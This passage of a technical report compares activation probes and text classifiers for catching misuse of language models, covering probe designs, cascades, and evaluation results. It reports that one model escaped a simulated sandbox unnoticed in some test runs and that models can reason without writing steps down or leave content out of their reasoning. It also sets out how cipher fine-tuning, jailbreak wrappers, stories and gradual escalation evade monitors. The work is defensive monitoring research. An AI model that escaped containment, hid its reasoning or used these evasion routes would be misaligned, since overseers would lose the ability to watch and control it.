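Adding harmless text cannot lower the maximum score, so it no longer hides an attack, and MultiMax missed only 0.4% of long attacks. But each additional token is another chance for a harmless word to score highly by accident, and a prompt can contain 900,000 tokens. The probe flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82%.

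The probe the team chose is a compromise between the two. It computes an attention-weighted average within every stretch of ten consecutive tokens, then takes the highest of these averages. A harmful passage can still stand out in a very long prompt because the probe averages its tokens only with their neighbours. One misleading token usually matters less than in MultiMax, since the other nine can bring the average down.

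| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention over ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

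The second row shows the moving-average method from Anthropic's 2025 study. It solves the dilution problem but raises far too many false alarms on long harmless prompts. It also flagged 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity.

The last row shows that an ordinary attention probe can also learn to handle long inputs if it is trained on them, but the activations take up a lot of memory. In a model with 4,096 two-byte numbers per activation, a million-token prompt produces about 8 gigabytes of activations at a single layer. The full set of long examples did not fit in the memory of Google's accelerators, so the team had to keep moving data in and out, and training cost 22 times as much. Each new model needs its own probe, so this cost recurs.

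Anthropic's team had the same bottleneck, even with shorter examples, because their probes read every layer. They found that recomputing the activations during training was faster than saving and loading them. They could also train several versions of a probe on each set of activations.

Google DeepMind automated part of the search for better designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs and found solutions similar to MultiMax without being given that idea. The best one performed about as well as the ten-token design, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

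Such comparisons are difficult because two probes with the same design and data can differ noticeably when training starts from different random weights. Kramár and colleagues therefore trained each design 100 times and kept the version with the lowest validation error. Picking the best run lowered the weighted test error by a median of only 0.003, while switching from the averaged linear probe to the best design lowered it by 0.039.

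### Why the training data must vary

A better pooling method helps a probe find a harmful passage in a long prompt, but the probe must also be trained to distinguish harmful passages from harmless ones.

Kramár and colleagues therefore included "hard negatives", harmless requests that resemble attacks, which serve the same purpose as the harmless topics in Anthropic's constitution. One example is a question about how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax exploited a flaw in the Apache Struts software. They also included conversations that begin innocently and become malicious over several turns, and similar ones that stay harmless. The malicious conversations train the probe to respond to evidence that accumulates gradually, and the harmless ones train it not to flag every long discussion of security.

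The test data deliberately differed from the training data. For example, the ordinary traffic came from one Google product in training and from another in testing. The results are therefore a better guide to real use, where a probe will encounter kinds of conversation that nobody anticipated.

Even the selected probe had uneven results. It missed only 2.4% of harmful requests wrapped in known jailbreaks, although its training data contained no jailbreaks. The averaged linear probe missed 70% of these requests, so the probe's design can help with unfamiliar attacks as well as long inputs. But the selected probe missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, which were included in its training data, and 42% of attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as stories. It also flagged 11% of harmless multi-turn conversations, though this figure is rough because the set apparently had only 61 conversations.

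Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a suitable design and varied training data to generalise widely. Their evidence for the importance of design is more direct, because they compared many designs trained on the same data. The probes' weakness on rewritten attacks suggests that pooling alone will not be enough. A harmful request disguised as a story may produce different activations from a direct one, and no way of combining token scores can recover a signal the scores do not contain.

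Nobody has yet shown how well the Google and Anthropic approaches would work together. Google's probes read one layer in the middle of the model and classify only the user's input, while Anthropic's read all layers and also cover the model's reply. Kramár and colleagues suggest that their methods could be adapted to combine Google's ten-token windows with Anthropic's use of every layer.

### Computing needed per token

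A linear probe needs two operations for each number in an activation, a multiplication and an addition. If the model has L layers and each activation contains d numbers, a probe that reads every layer needs about 2 × L × d operations per token. The figure of 377,000 given earlier is for Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, which Cunningham and colleagues assume to have 46 layers with 4,096 numbers each:

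2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832

The usual estimate for a language model is two operations per parameter per token. A text classifier built from Gemma 3 4B, which has about 4 billion parameters, would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe. This estimate leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the conversation.

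The dimensions in this example are too small. The released version of Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers with 5,376 numbers each, which raises the probe's total to about 667,000 operations. The classifier still requires 12,000 times as many, so the correction hardly affects the argument. The guarded model itself requires about 54 billion operations per token, and the probe adds just over 0.001% to that.

Google's probes read only one layer but pass each activation through a small neural network, so the formula does not apply to them directly. Kramár and colleagues put their computation at less than one ten-thousandth of a language model monitor's. An attention probe does not have to reprocess the conversation at every new token, because the server can keep running totals of the weights and the weighted scores. These figures cover only the probe's own calculations, and sending activations to the probe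 in a live service can add overhead.

Because probes need little compute, they are also useful beyond misuse detection. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes as "Layer 0" of the system that monitors the company's own models for misbehaviour during internal use. The later layers are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, which all need far more compute per case.

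## What text classifiers and probes each detect and miss

Text classifiers and probes catch similar shares of plainly worded harmful requests, but their results diverge when an attacker disguises a request or spreads it over a long session. Probes have done better on innocent-looking text with a hidden message and at finding the harmful steps in an agent's work. Text classifiers have done better on attacks rewritten as stories, and they have interrupted fewer ordinary coding sessions. However, most published comparisons are between a probe trained for the task and a general language model that was only prompted, so they don't isolate the effect of reading activations.

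### Plain requests and rewritten ones

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran both kinds of detector on the same cybersecurity test sets. They prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge each input, and compared them with their selected probe, which averages over ten-token windows.

| Kind of input | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, plain attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
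| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% | 13.4% |
| Attacks wrapped in known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% | 10.6% |
| Attacks built up over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% | 20.9% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% | 33.9% |
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% | 6.7% |

The probe and Flash missed the same share of plain attacks, but the probe missed far fewer attacks wrapped in known jailbreaks. Some of these jailbreaks add a string of characters to the request. The study doesn't establish why the probe did better on them, but text designed to mislead a language model could also mislead the language model that judges it.

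Flash missed about half as many attacks as the probe did when the attacks were gradual or disguised as stories. A general model can follow a plot and infer what a reader would learn from it. The probe's training data included gradual attacks but none disguised as stories.

Some of these differences come from the detectors' thresholds. The Gemini classifiers answered yes or no, so the team could not adjust their thresholds as it did for the probes. Pro missed more attacks than Flash in every category and flagged fewer harmless prompts, as a classifier with a higher threshold would. The moving-average probe missed 14% of stories and 5% of gradual attacks, but it flagged 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

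### Enciphered requests

A probe can detect only what is encoded in the guarded model's activations. If a request is in a cipher the model cannot decode, the activations may show that the text is strange but not what it means. Missing such a request does little damage, because the model cannot answer it either.

Encoded text is dangerous when the guarded model can decode it but the monitor can't. Text classifiers are usually smaller than the models they guard, so attackers can look for codes that exploit this difference. A probe should avoid this weakness because it uses the larger model's own computation.

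*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) studies attackers who teach a model a secret code. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. An attacker can fine-tune the model first on harmless text in a cipher, then on harmful questions and answers in the same cipher. In a cipher called EndSpeak, the last words of a poem's lines form the hidden message, so anyone who inspects the training data sees only poems.

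The team fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B separately on each dataset. They then trained one linear probe on activations at the last token of each prompt, taken from several of the fine-tuned versions. They compared the probe with OpenAI's moderation classifier and two prompted monitors, a Claude Sonnet model and the fine-tuned Llama model itself. The table shows how many harmful messages each detected.

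| Cipher | In the probe's training data | Probe | Claude Sonnet | Fine-tuned Llama | OpenAI moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number codes for letters | Yes | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 0% |
| First word of each line of a poem | Yes | 100% | 45.8% | 87.4% | 0% |
| Last word of each line of a poem | No, but a similar cipher was | 99.3% | 80.7% | 88.5% | 0.2% |
| Shuffled alphabet | No, but other shuffles were | 96.8% | 100% | 99.7% | 0% |
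| Grid positions for letters | No | 99.5% | 100% | 99.7% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet detected every message in the three ciphers that look like gibberish. Its prompt told it to reject encrypted messages, so it could detect these without decoding them. Two ciphers produce poems that look like ordinary text, and Claude Sonnet missed 19% of harmful messages in one and 54% in the other. The probe had a clear advantage on these poems.

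The enciphered tests contained only harmful messages, so a probe that reacted to any cipher would have scored just as well. Youstra and colleagues conclude that their probe learned a notion of harm that does not depend on the encoding. The probe did separate harmful from harmless requests in plain text, but confirming that it does the same in cipher would require testing it on harmless messages hidden in the same kinds of poem.

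A probe can miss an enciphered request even when the guarded model understands it. A probe trained only on plain text had limited success with unseen ciphers. Adding one family of ciphers to the training data improved it dramatically, and each further family helped. The model's activations may represent the meaning of an enciphered request in a form that a probe trained on plain text does not detect, so developers need to include disguised examples in the training data.

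The team dropped two more secure ciphers from the benchmark because the fine-tuned model could not write harmful answers in them. Stronger models will probably learn such ciphers. The researchers found that the gap between a model's reasoning in plain text and in cipher shrinks as models get larger. They did not test attackers who adapt to the probe.

A model may also represent a request's meaning only after it begins to reply. In the attack that scatters a question through a computer program, the model reassembles the question in its answer. A probe that reads only the input, as Google's does, could miss the question, but one that also covers the reply might still detect it.

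Replies in coded language, such as the food flavourings described earlier, raise a similar issue. To write useful instructions, the guarded model has to keep track of what the coded terms stand for, so its activations probably reflect those meanings.

### Long agent sessions and the Iris Cyber Probe

An agent is a model that carries out a task by using tools, for example to run commands on a computer. Its sessions can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, with a few harmful steps among many harmless ones. The Iris Cyber Probe, which Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI built for the company's model Beam, is designed to find those harmful steps.

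Iris reads one layer of Beam. A small neural network reduces each activation from 5,120 numbers to 64 features. These go into a recurrent unit called a minGRU, which carries a memory of 128 numbers from token to token and updates it as follows:

s_t = (1 − g_t) · s_{t−1} + g_t · c_t

Here s_t is the memory after token t, and c_t is the new content from that token. The gate g_t has a value between 0 and 1 for each number in the memory, which sets how much of the old number the new content replaces. The probe computes g_t and c_t from the current token's features, and its harm score is a weighted sum of the numbers in s_t.

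The gate lets the probe learn which information to keep in memory. If g stays at 0.001 through 100 tokens of routine program output, about 90% of the earlier memory survives. The moving average in Anthropic's 2025 study halves the influence of earlier tokens at every step, so almost none of it remains after ten steps. Iris can therefore use an earlier message to interpret a later command, in addition to any context already in Beam's activations.

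Iris also learns from more detailed labels than most probes. A language model judge divides each conversation into chunks, each containing a distinct request, action or explanation. It then works through a fixed set of policy questions about each chunk, taking the earlier conversation into account. When an answer is uncertain, it moves to more specific questions or follows both possible answers. It labels a chunk only if every path leads to the same verdict.

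The training set has 52,387 conversations and just over a million labelled chunks, about 22% of them harmful. Slightly more than half of the conversations come from deployment. About a third come from an automated attacker that tried to get agents to do harmful work in real or simulated computer environments, and two outside vendors supplied the rest. Iris was still improving when trained on the full set, whereas Anthropic's linear probe stopped improving after a quarter of the data. Iris may benefit from more data because it has about 350,000 weights and a memory to train.

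The test set has 6,282 other conversations, with 25,004 harmful chunks and 91,585 harmless ones. The median conversation is about 19,000 tokens long. Alfano and colleagues compared Iris with three general language models. For each chunk, these models received the cyber policy and the conversation up to the end of that chunk, and returned a score from 0 to 100. The table shows Iris and Kimi K3, which found more harmful chunks than the other text monitors. Their thresholds were set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions.

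| Result on the test set | Iris | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks detected | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmful user requests detected | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| Harmful assistance by the model detected | 92.4% | 67.5% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Sessions containing harm detected | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |

Iris's main advantage is in locating harm within a session. It is much better when the system has to stop a particular command, especially at recognising harmful work by the model itself. The two are nearly equal at this setting in detecting whether a session contains any misuse. At a stricter setting, which allowed flags on at most 1% of harmless validation sessions, Iris also detected more of the sessions containing misuse, 80% against 65%.

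Iris flagged more harmless chunks than Kimi K3, but that does not explain its lead. When Alfano and colleagues averaged each detector's results over false-positive rates from 0 to 10%, Iris caught 78% of harmful chunks and Kimi K3 caught 58%. A probe without a memory, which scored each token separately, caught 69%.

In one session, a user presented the permanent erasure of a billing database as routine clean-up. Iris flagged the request, the agent's reasoning and the command that followed. Kimi K3 came close to flagging the request. It gave a score of 55, which under its instructions means slightly more likely to be prohibited than not, but its threshold was 63. Alfano and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the difference, so it does not show how often such cases occur.

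The comparison favours Iris in two ways. Kimi K3 had only a prompt and one call per chunk, while Iris was trained on a million examples. The same judge labelled the training and test data, so Iris had learned that judge's interpretation of the policy, including any mistakes. Some of Kimi K3's misses may be borderline cases where it applied the policy differently from the judge.

A fairer test would compare Iris with a text classifier fine-tuned on the same chunks. The closest evidence is from Cunningham and colleagues, whose probe nearly matched a text classifier trained on the same kind of data about weapons. Their probe was linear and the subject was different, so the result does not settle how such a classifier would compare with Iris, but it suggests that much of the 20-point gap could come from training.

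Of the 2,828 test sessions that contained harm, 28% had their first alert from Iris only after the first harmful chunk, and 6% had none. The first alert came during that chunk in 56% of sessions and before it in 10%. Both kinds of monitor became less accurate as the conversation before a chunk grew longer. Iris remained more accurate than the other kind throughout, although only 29 sessions reached 128,000 tokens before the chunk being assessed.

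The ranking changed on isolated requests. Alfano and colleagues tested the monitors on 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless requests from CyberSecEval, Meta's set of security tests. With the thresholds unchanged, Iris caught 78.7% of the harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and flagged 2.9%. Averaged over false-positive rates from 0 to 10%, Iris caught 75% of the harmful requests and the three text monitors caught between 77% and 80%. The text monitors' leads are small, and Kimi K3's is within the margin of error. Most of Iris's training data consists of long agent sessions, so single questions are less similar to what it was trained on.

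### Harmless replies to harmful requests

When a model refuses a harmful request or answers it with safe advice, a monitor should flag the request but let the reply through. Otherwise it may block the refusal or interrupt a model that is steering the user towards something legitimate.

Both kinds of detector have difficulty judging a reply separately from the harmful request that prompted it. An exchange classifier reads the request and reply together. A probe reads the activations at each word of the reply, but these also carry information about the request, and Iris's own memory can carry that information forward too.

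More detailed training labels can help probes find much more harm. Alfano and colleagues trained matched pairs of recurrent probes, one with a label for each chunk and the other with one label for the whole session. In one pair, the probe with chunk labels found 74% of harmful assistance, averaged over false-positive rates up to 10%, while the probe with session labels found 27%. For harmful requests, the figures were 81% and 32%. Session labels worked slightly better for deciding whether a session contained any harm, so the best labels depend on what the alert will trigger.

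Even with chunk labels, Iris flagged 21% of the harmless chunks in sessions that also contained harm, but only 0.8% of chunks in entirely harmless sessions. These rates imply that more than nine in ten of its false flags were in harmful sessions, so the overall false-positive rate of 10.8% greatly overstates the effect on innocent users. Some of those flags may have been correct, because when the researchers inspected flagged chunks in harmful sessions, many that the judge had labelled harmless appeared to contain harm.

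Kimi K3's 7.2% is an average over both kinds of session, so it does not show whether Kimi K3 is better than Iris at letting a refusal through.

### Legitimate security and biology work

Iris flagged more harmless sessions than the text monitors did on SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions. It flagged 18 of 3,217 (0.56%), while the text monitor Kimi K3 flagged one and another text monitor flagged none. However, the text monitors judged most sessions as a whole after they had ended, with thresholds set for that purpose. Iris scored every token as it would in live use, and a single high score was enough to flag a session of up to a million tokens.

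In Google's tests, however, the probe flagged fewer harmless security questions that resemble attacks (6.7%) than Gemini 2.5 Flash did (14.1%). The probe had been trained on similar harmless questions, while Flash relied on a general prompt. Iris's performance also depended on the source of its training data. When Alfano and colleagues trained it only on conversations from their automated attacker, it caught 43% of harmful chunks in deployment and vendor data, averaged over false-positive rates up to 10%. It caught 69% when trained on a similar amount of data from all the sources.

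Iris also had a higher false-positive rate in real use than in synthetic tests. At the 5% setting, it flagged 6.9% of harmless sessions from deployment, compared with 2.5% of those from the automated attacker.

There is less evidence on biology and chemistry, and it favours text classifiers. Anthropic's probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than its text classifiers did, although the team had matched their false-positive rates on everyday conversations. Matching rates on everyday traffic can hide a difference that mainly affects scientists. The probe may have flagged more of these requests because a linear probe responds partly to the subject, and legitimate work on toxins and pathogens has much in common with weapons work. A text classifier can use its many layers to weigh the details of the request.

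### Models that reason without writing it down

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a text monitor can use that reasoning as evidence. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that this evidence is becoming less dependable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

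The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 (Ifeng Tech) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that the institute found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing any steps, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. The institute also found that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning, though it tested this only by explicitly telling them to.

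Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models reason better without written steps when their base models are better at predicting text. They expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve.

These studies are mainly about misconduct by the AI system itself. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring as a way to detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved. When a user misuses the model, the request arrives as text, and the model's help must either reach the user in a usable form or take effect through the agent's actions. A text classifier can read all of this even if the model writes no reasoning. The AISI findings therefore do not show that text classifiers now miss more misuse by users.

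Text classifiers can miss harm that only the model's written reasoning would have revealed. A weaker model might need to decode an enciphered request in writing, where a classifier could read it, while a stronger model may decode it without writing out the steps. An agent's command can also look harmless unless its written reasoning explains the purpose. In one AISI experiment, the monitor could read only the agent's actions. With its safeguards switched off, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped from the weakest simulated sandbox without an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of all runs in which it refused.

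A probe could in principle detect silent reasoning, because that reasoning takes place in the activations, but the AISI experiments described here do not test this. A probe also depends on its labels. If the harmful part of the reasoning never appears in writing, a judge that reads only text could label the conversation harmless, and the probe would then learn to ignore the signal it was meant to find.

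### Strengths and blind spots

| Kind of case | Text classifier | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Strong, with a small lead over Iris at low false-positive rates | Strong; Google's probe equalled Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Known jailbreak wrapped around a request | Prompted Gemini models missed 9–11% | Google's probe missed 2% |
| Story or gradual escalation | Better, but Flash still missed 14–21% | Weak; Google's probe missed 26–42% |
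| Cipher that looks like gibberish | Can flag it as suspicious without decoding it | Strong if the model can read it and the training data includes ciphers |
| Hidden message in innocent-looking text | Weak unless the classifier can find the message | Strong in one study, which did not test harmless hidden messages |
| Long agent session | Can tell that a session contains harm, but often misses individual steps | Better at locating harmful steps, though some alerts come late |
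| Harmless reply to a harmful request | May react to the request; little direct evidence | Chunk labels help, but Iris flagged 21% of harmless chunks in harmful sessions |
| Legitimate security work | Very few alerts on ordinary coding; more on questions that resemble attacks | Some alerts on ordinary coding; depends heavily on harmless training examples |
| Legitimate biology and chemistry | Fewer false alarms in Anthropic's study | More false alarms in Anthropic's study |
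| Reasoning that the model does not write down | Cannot read it, but can still judge the request, reply and actions | Might detect it, but needs suitable labels and tests |

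## Joining probes and classifiers in one decision

Anthropic's production system bases each refusal on two detectors. A linear probe screens every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 is writing its reply. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system escalates the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, which reads the request and the reply together. Cunningham and colleagues combine the two logits in a weighted average:

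z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

The system refuses when z_final exceeds a final threshold. Anthropic tested it on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, where it scored exchanges without affecting users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

The developer of such a system has to choose which detector runs first, how much to escalate, how to combine the scores and where to set the final threshold. The table shows how these choices interact, using invented logits, an escalation threshold of −2 and a final threshold of 2.

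| Exchange | Probe logit | Classifier logit | Combined logit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe request | −8 | Not computed | Not computed | Allowed |
| Harmless toxicology question | 4 | −3 | 0.85 | Allowed |
| Attack with a weak probe signal | −1 | 6 | 2.15 | Refused |
| Attack that the probe misses | −3 | Not computed | Not computed | Allowed |

The toxicology question gets through because the classifier's low score outweighs the probe's false alarm. In the attack with a weak probe signal, the classifier's score is high enough to make up for it. The last attack would also have had a combined logit above 2 if the classifier had given it a 9, but the system never ran the classifier.

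### Which detector goes first

A detector that is too inaccurate to use alone can still be a good first stage, provided that it escalates nearly every attack.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, a category that includes medical and investment advice as well as misuse. At a false-positive rate of 1%, their best probe found 43% of these conversations and the best language model found 55%. Neither would be good enough alone if every flag led to a refusal. The probe found many more at a false-positive rate of 20–40%, which is acceptable for a first stage if the developer can run the extra checks.

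Cunningham and colleagues (2025) compared several detectors as the first stage of a two-stage system, with the same large classifier as the second stage. A moving-average probe and a copy of the guarded model with one retrained layer did best. Each reduced computation by more than a factor of ten with no significant loss of performance. The probe was the better choice when the first stage had to use less than 5% of the large classifier's computation. In a two-stage system, only the exchanges that the first stage escalates have to wait for the second.

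The developer must also decide what the first stage should screen for. Anthropic's probe screens for harmful exchanges, while the first tier of OpenAI's GPT-5 safeguards checked only whether the content was related to biology. A topic filter sends a lot of legitimate biology to the second stage, so it saves less computation. But to get past it, an attacker has to conceal the subject, not just the purpose.

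Developers usually run a language model after the probe because they expect the model to be more accurate. Alfano and colleagues' Iris probe was an exception on long agent sessions, but a text monitor run after it might still help clear false alarms.

The choice of first stage also affects security, because an attacker who gets past it never faces the second. Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its output. McKenzie and colleagues are more cautious, noting that targeted attacks can defeat linear probes, although such attacks often require access to the model's internals. Simple wording could also cause errors in their own probe, whose score fell when they put a request for instructions on harassing people after a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona.

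### How much to escalate

The cost of a two-stage system is

C = c₁ + f · c₂

where c₁ is the cost of running the first stage on an exchange, c₂ is the cost of the second stage, and f is the escalation rate. In the 2025 study, Cunningham and colleagues calculated f from harmless examples alone, on the assumption that harmful ones make up a negligible share of real traffic.

Setting c₂ to 1 makes it easy to compare Anthropic's earlier text-only cascade with the production system.

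| First stage | c₁ | f | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; the main classifier reads everything | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| Small text classifier | 0.33 | 10% | 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 |
| Linear probe | about 0 | 5.5% | 0.055 |

Dividing 0.43 by 0.055 gives 7.8, which agrees with the roughly eightfold reduction in compute that Cunningham and colleagues report. Most of the reduction comes from replacing the small text classifier. A first stage that added no compute but still escalated 10% would bring the total down to 0.10, a 4.3-fold reduction. The lower escalation rate accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8.

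The escalation rate also matters much more when the first stage is a probe. With the small text classifier in front, halving the rate from 10% to 5% would reduce the total only from 0.43 to 0.38, because the classifier would still run on everything. The same change would roughly halve the total with a probe, which adds almost no compute.

The formula is approximate. The newer second-stage model needs about a third as much computing as the exchange classifier from the earlier design. Since the production system escalates only 5.5% of exchanges, it should need about 54 times less computing than that earlier classifier, but the reported reduction is about 40-fold. The formula also applies only if escalated exchanges are of average length. If they were twice as long, the relative computing would be 0.11 instead of 0.055.

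Cunningham and colleagues could have escalated even less. On their collection of attacks by human testers, a cascade of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier stopped more attacks than the classifier alone, with a hundredth of the computing. The second stage uses nearly all of a cascade's computing, so this implies an escalation rate of around 1%. The production system escalates over five times as much, which gives some protection against new attacks that the probe scores lower than the ones in the collection.

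Escalating more inputs can also make a system less accurate if the second detector's verdict replaces the first's. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that their cascade made the fewest errors when the probe passed about 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Beyond that point, Flash's verdict replaced the probe's on inputs that the probe classified more accurately.

The best escalation rate depends on the task. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested cascades that look for several types of false or unsupported statement in model output. For three types, accuracy was highest when the first stage escalated 20–30% of cases, and it fell at higher rates. For another type, the best cascade escalated nothing. A developer who adds a new category of misuse should therefore measure the best rate again.

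Which cases the system escalates also matters. McKenzie and colleagues ranked conversations by probe score and sent the ones closest to the median to a language model. This worked in their tests because half of the conversations were high-stakes, so the uncertain ones were near the middle of the ranking. On a public service, where nearly all conversations are harmless, the ones near the median would be ordinary requests. The uncertain cases would be near the top, and Anthropic's single threshold escalates those.

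### One million exchanges

Suppose the production system screens one million exchanges, 200 of which are harmful. At Anthropic's reported rates, it would escalate 55,000 exchanges and refuse 500. The split between harmful and harmless exchanges below is invented. It assumes that the probe escalates 190 of the harmful exchanges and that the system refuses 180 of them based on the combined score.

| Stage | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
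|---|---|---|---|
| All exchanges | 200 | 999,800 | 1,000,000 |
| Allowed on the probe's score alone | 10 | 944,990 | 945,000 |
| Escalated to the classifier | 190 | 54,810 | 55,000 |
| Allowed on the combined score | 10 | 54,490 | 54,500 |
| Refused | 180 | 320 | 500 |

The second stage clears more than 99% of what the probe escalates, but most of its refusals (320 of 500) are mistakes. These mistakes affect about one harmless exchange in 3,100, so few users would notice them.

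The proportion of refusals that are mistaken depends heavily on how common misuse is. If only 20 of the million exchanges were harmful, at least 480 of the 500 refusals would be wrong, even if the detectors caught all 20. Anthropic describes 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the figure covers all refusals, including correct ones. Wrongful refusals therefore cannot exceed 500 per million and could be far fewer.

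Even a perfect classifier would catch only 190 of the 200 attacks, because the probe did not escalate the other ten. The developer can raise that limit by lowering the escalation threshold or improving the probe. The system's records will not show the ten missed attacks unless someone checks a sample of unflagged traffic.

### What a gate can and cannot add

In the simplest cascade, the first detector only selects which exchanges go to the second detector, whose score alone then determines whether the system blocks them. The system therefore blocks an exchange only if both detectors flag it. Compared with running the second detector on every exchange at the same threshold, this saves computation, but it can miss exchanges that the second detector would have flagged and cannot catch any additional ones.

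A gate can improve accuracy in one limited way, by preventing some of the second detector's false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found that a plain gate often did slightly better than the large classifier alone. When the escalation threshold was low enough, the first stage screened out many more harmless exchanges than harmful ones among those the classifier would have flagged. A developer could then lower the classifier's threshold to catch more attacks without raising the overall false-positive rate. The team warned that this improvement, measured on a fixed test set, may disappear if attackers can reliably avoid triggering the first stage.

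Two studies of text-based cascades show the same trade-off in other tasks. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) looked for risk factors for psychological harm in conversations with language models. Its linear first stage sent 27% of cases to a language model judge. The cascade had the highest precision, with 86% of its flags correct, but the judge had the highest recall when it read every case.

*Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested detectors for instructions planted in legal contracts to manipulate AI systems. Claude Haiku 4.5 read every contract, and the larger Opus 4.8 reviewed only those that Haiku flagged. The review reduced the false-positive rate to zero without losing any of Haiku's correct detections, and the cascade cost 6.5 times less than using Opus on every contract. Filtering Haiku's flags by its own confidence, instead of sending them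 to Opus, would have saved another 0.02 cents per contract, but recall would have been 84.4% rather than 90%, and some false alarms would have remained.

### Averaging the scores

Averaging the two scores can catch attacks that neither detector would block alone. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on the attacks they had used to evaluate the probe alone, again setting every detector and combination to flag 0.1% of ordinary WildChat conversations. The probe and the Haiku-based classifier together let through the fewest attacks, substantially fewer than either one alone. Pairing the two text classifiers helped only modestly, even though that pair needs more computation. This may be because the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores were with each other.

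The team tuned the weights for each pair on the test set, choosing those that let through the fewest attacks. This makes the results somewhat optimistic, because the weights could fit peculiarities of those attacks. But for the probe and the Haiku-based classifier, equal weights did nearly as well, so the tuning probably accounts for little of the gain. The production weights of 0.55 and 0.45 are also close to equal.

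Averaging logits gives a confident detector more influence than averaging probabilities does. The probabilities 0.99 and 0.999 are almost the same, but their logits are 4.6 and 6.9. If one detector gives 0.999 and the other gives 0.4, the average probability is about 0.70. The average logit is about 3.25, which corresponds to a probability of 0.96.

The weights mean little unless both detectors' logits are on similar scales. If the probe's logits typically ranged from −10 to 10 and the classifier's from −5 to 5, equal weights would give the probe about twice as much influence. A weight of 0.55 therefore does not mean that the probe contributes 55% of the decision. A developer who retrains either detector should check the weights again, since the scale of its logits may change.

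McKenzie and colleagues also averaged the probe's score with the language model's for the conversations they sent to the language model, and used the probe's score alone for the rest. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen low-stakes one. When they sent 40% of conversations to a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the combination performed as well as using that model on every conversation. In general, adding the probe gave equal performance with a half to a third of the computation.

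Averaging the probe's scores with those of a fine-tuned Gemma model with 1 billion parameters worked better than the probe alone, even though the Gemma model by itself did worse than the probe. Combining the probe with the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama model with 70 billion parameters, saved computing but did not raise the monitor's best performance. Averaging therefore seems most useful when the two detectors are about equally good. If one is much better, the other may add more noise than information.

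The team also tried keeping the higher of the two scores and replacing the probe's score with the language model's. Averaging gave the most consistent results.

### Google's two thresholds

Kramár and colleagues could not average probe and classifier scores because their prompted Gemini classifiers output only yes or no. They used a cascade with two thresholds, in which Gemini classifies only the cases where the probe's score falls between them. A high enough probe score is sufficient to block a request, so this design, unlike a plain gate, can block attacks that Gemini would have missed.

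To find the best pair of thresholds, the team imagined starting with Gemini judging every input, then handing inputs over to the probe from both ends of its ranking. At the low end the probe clears inputs, and at the high end it flags them. Each handover saves one call to Gemini and changes the total error by

loss from the probe's verdict − loss from Gemini's verdict

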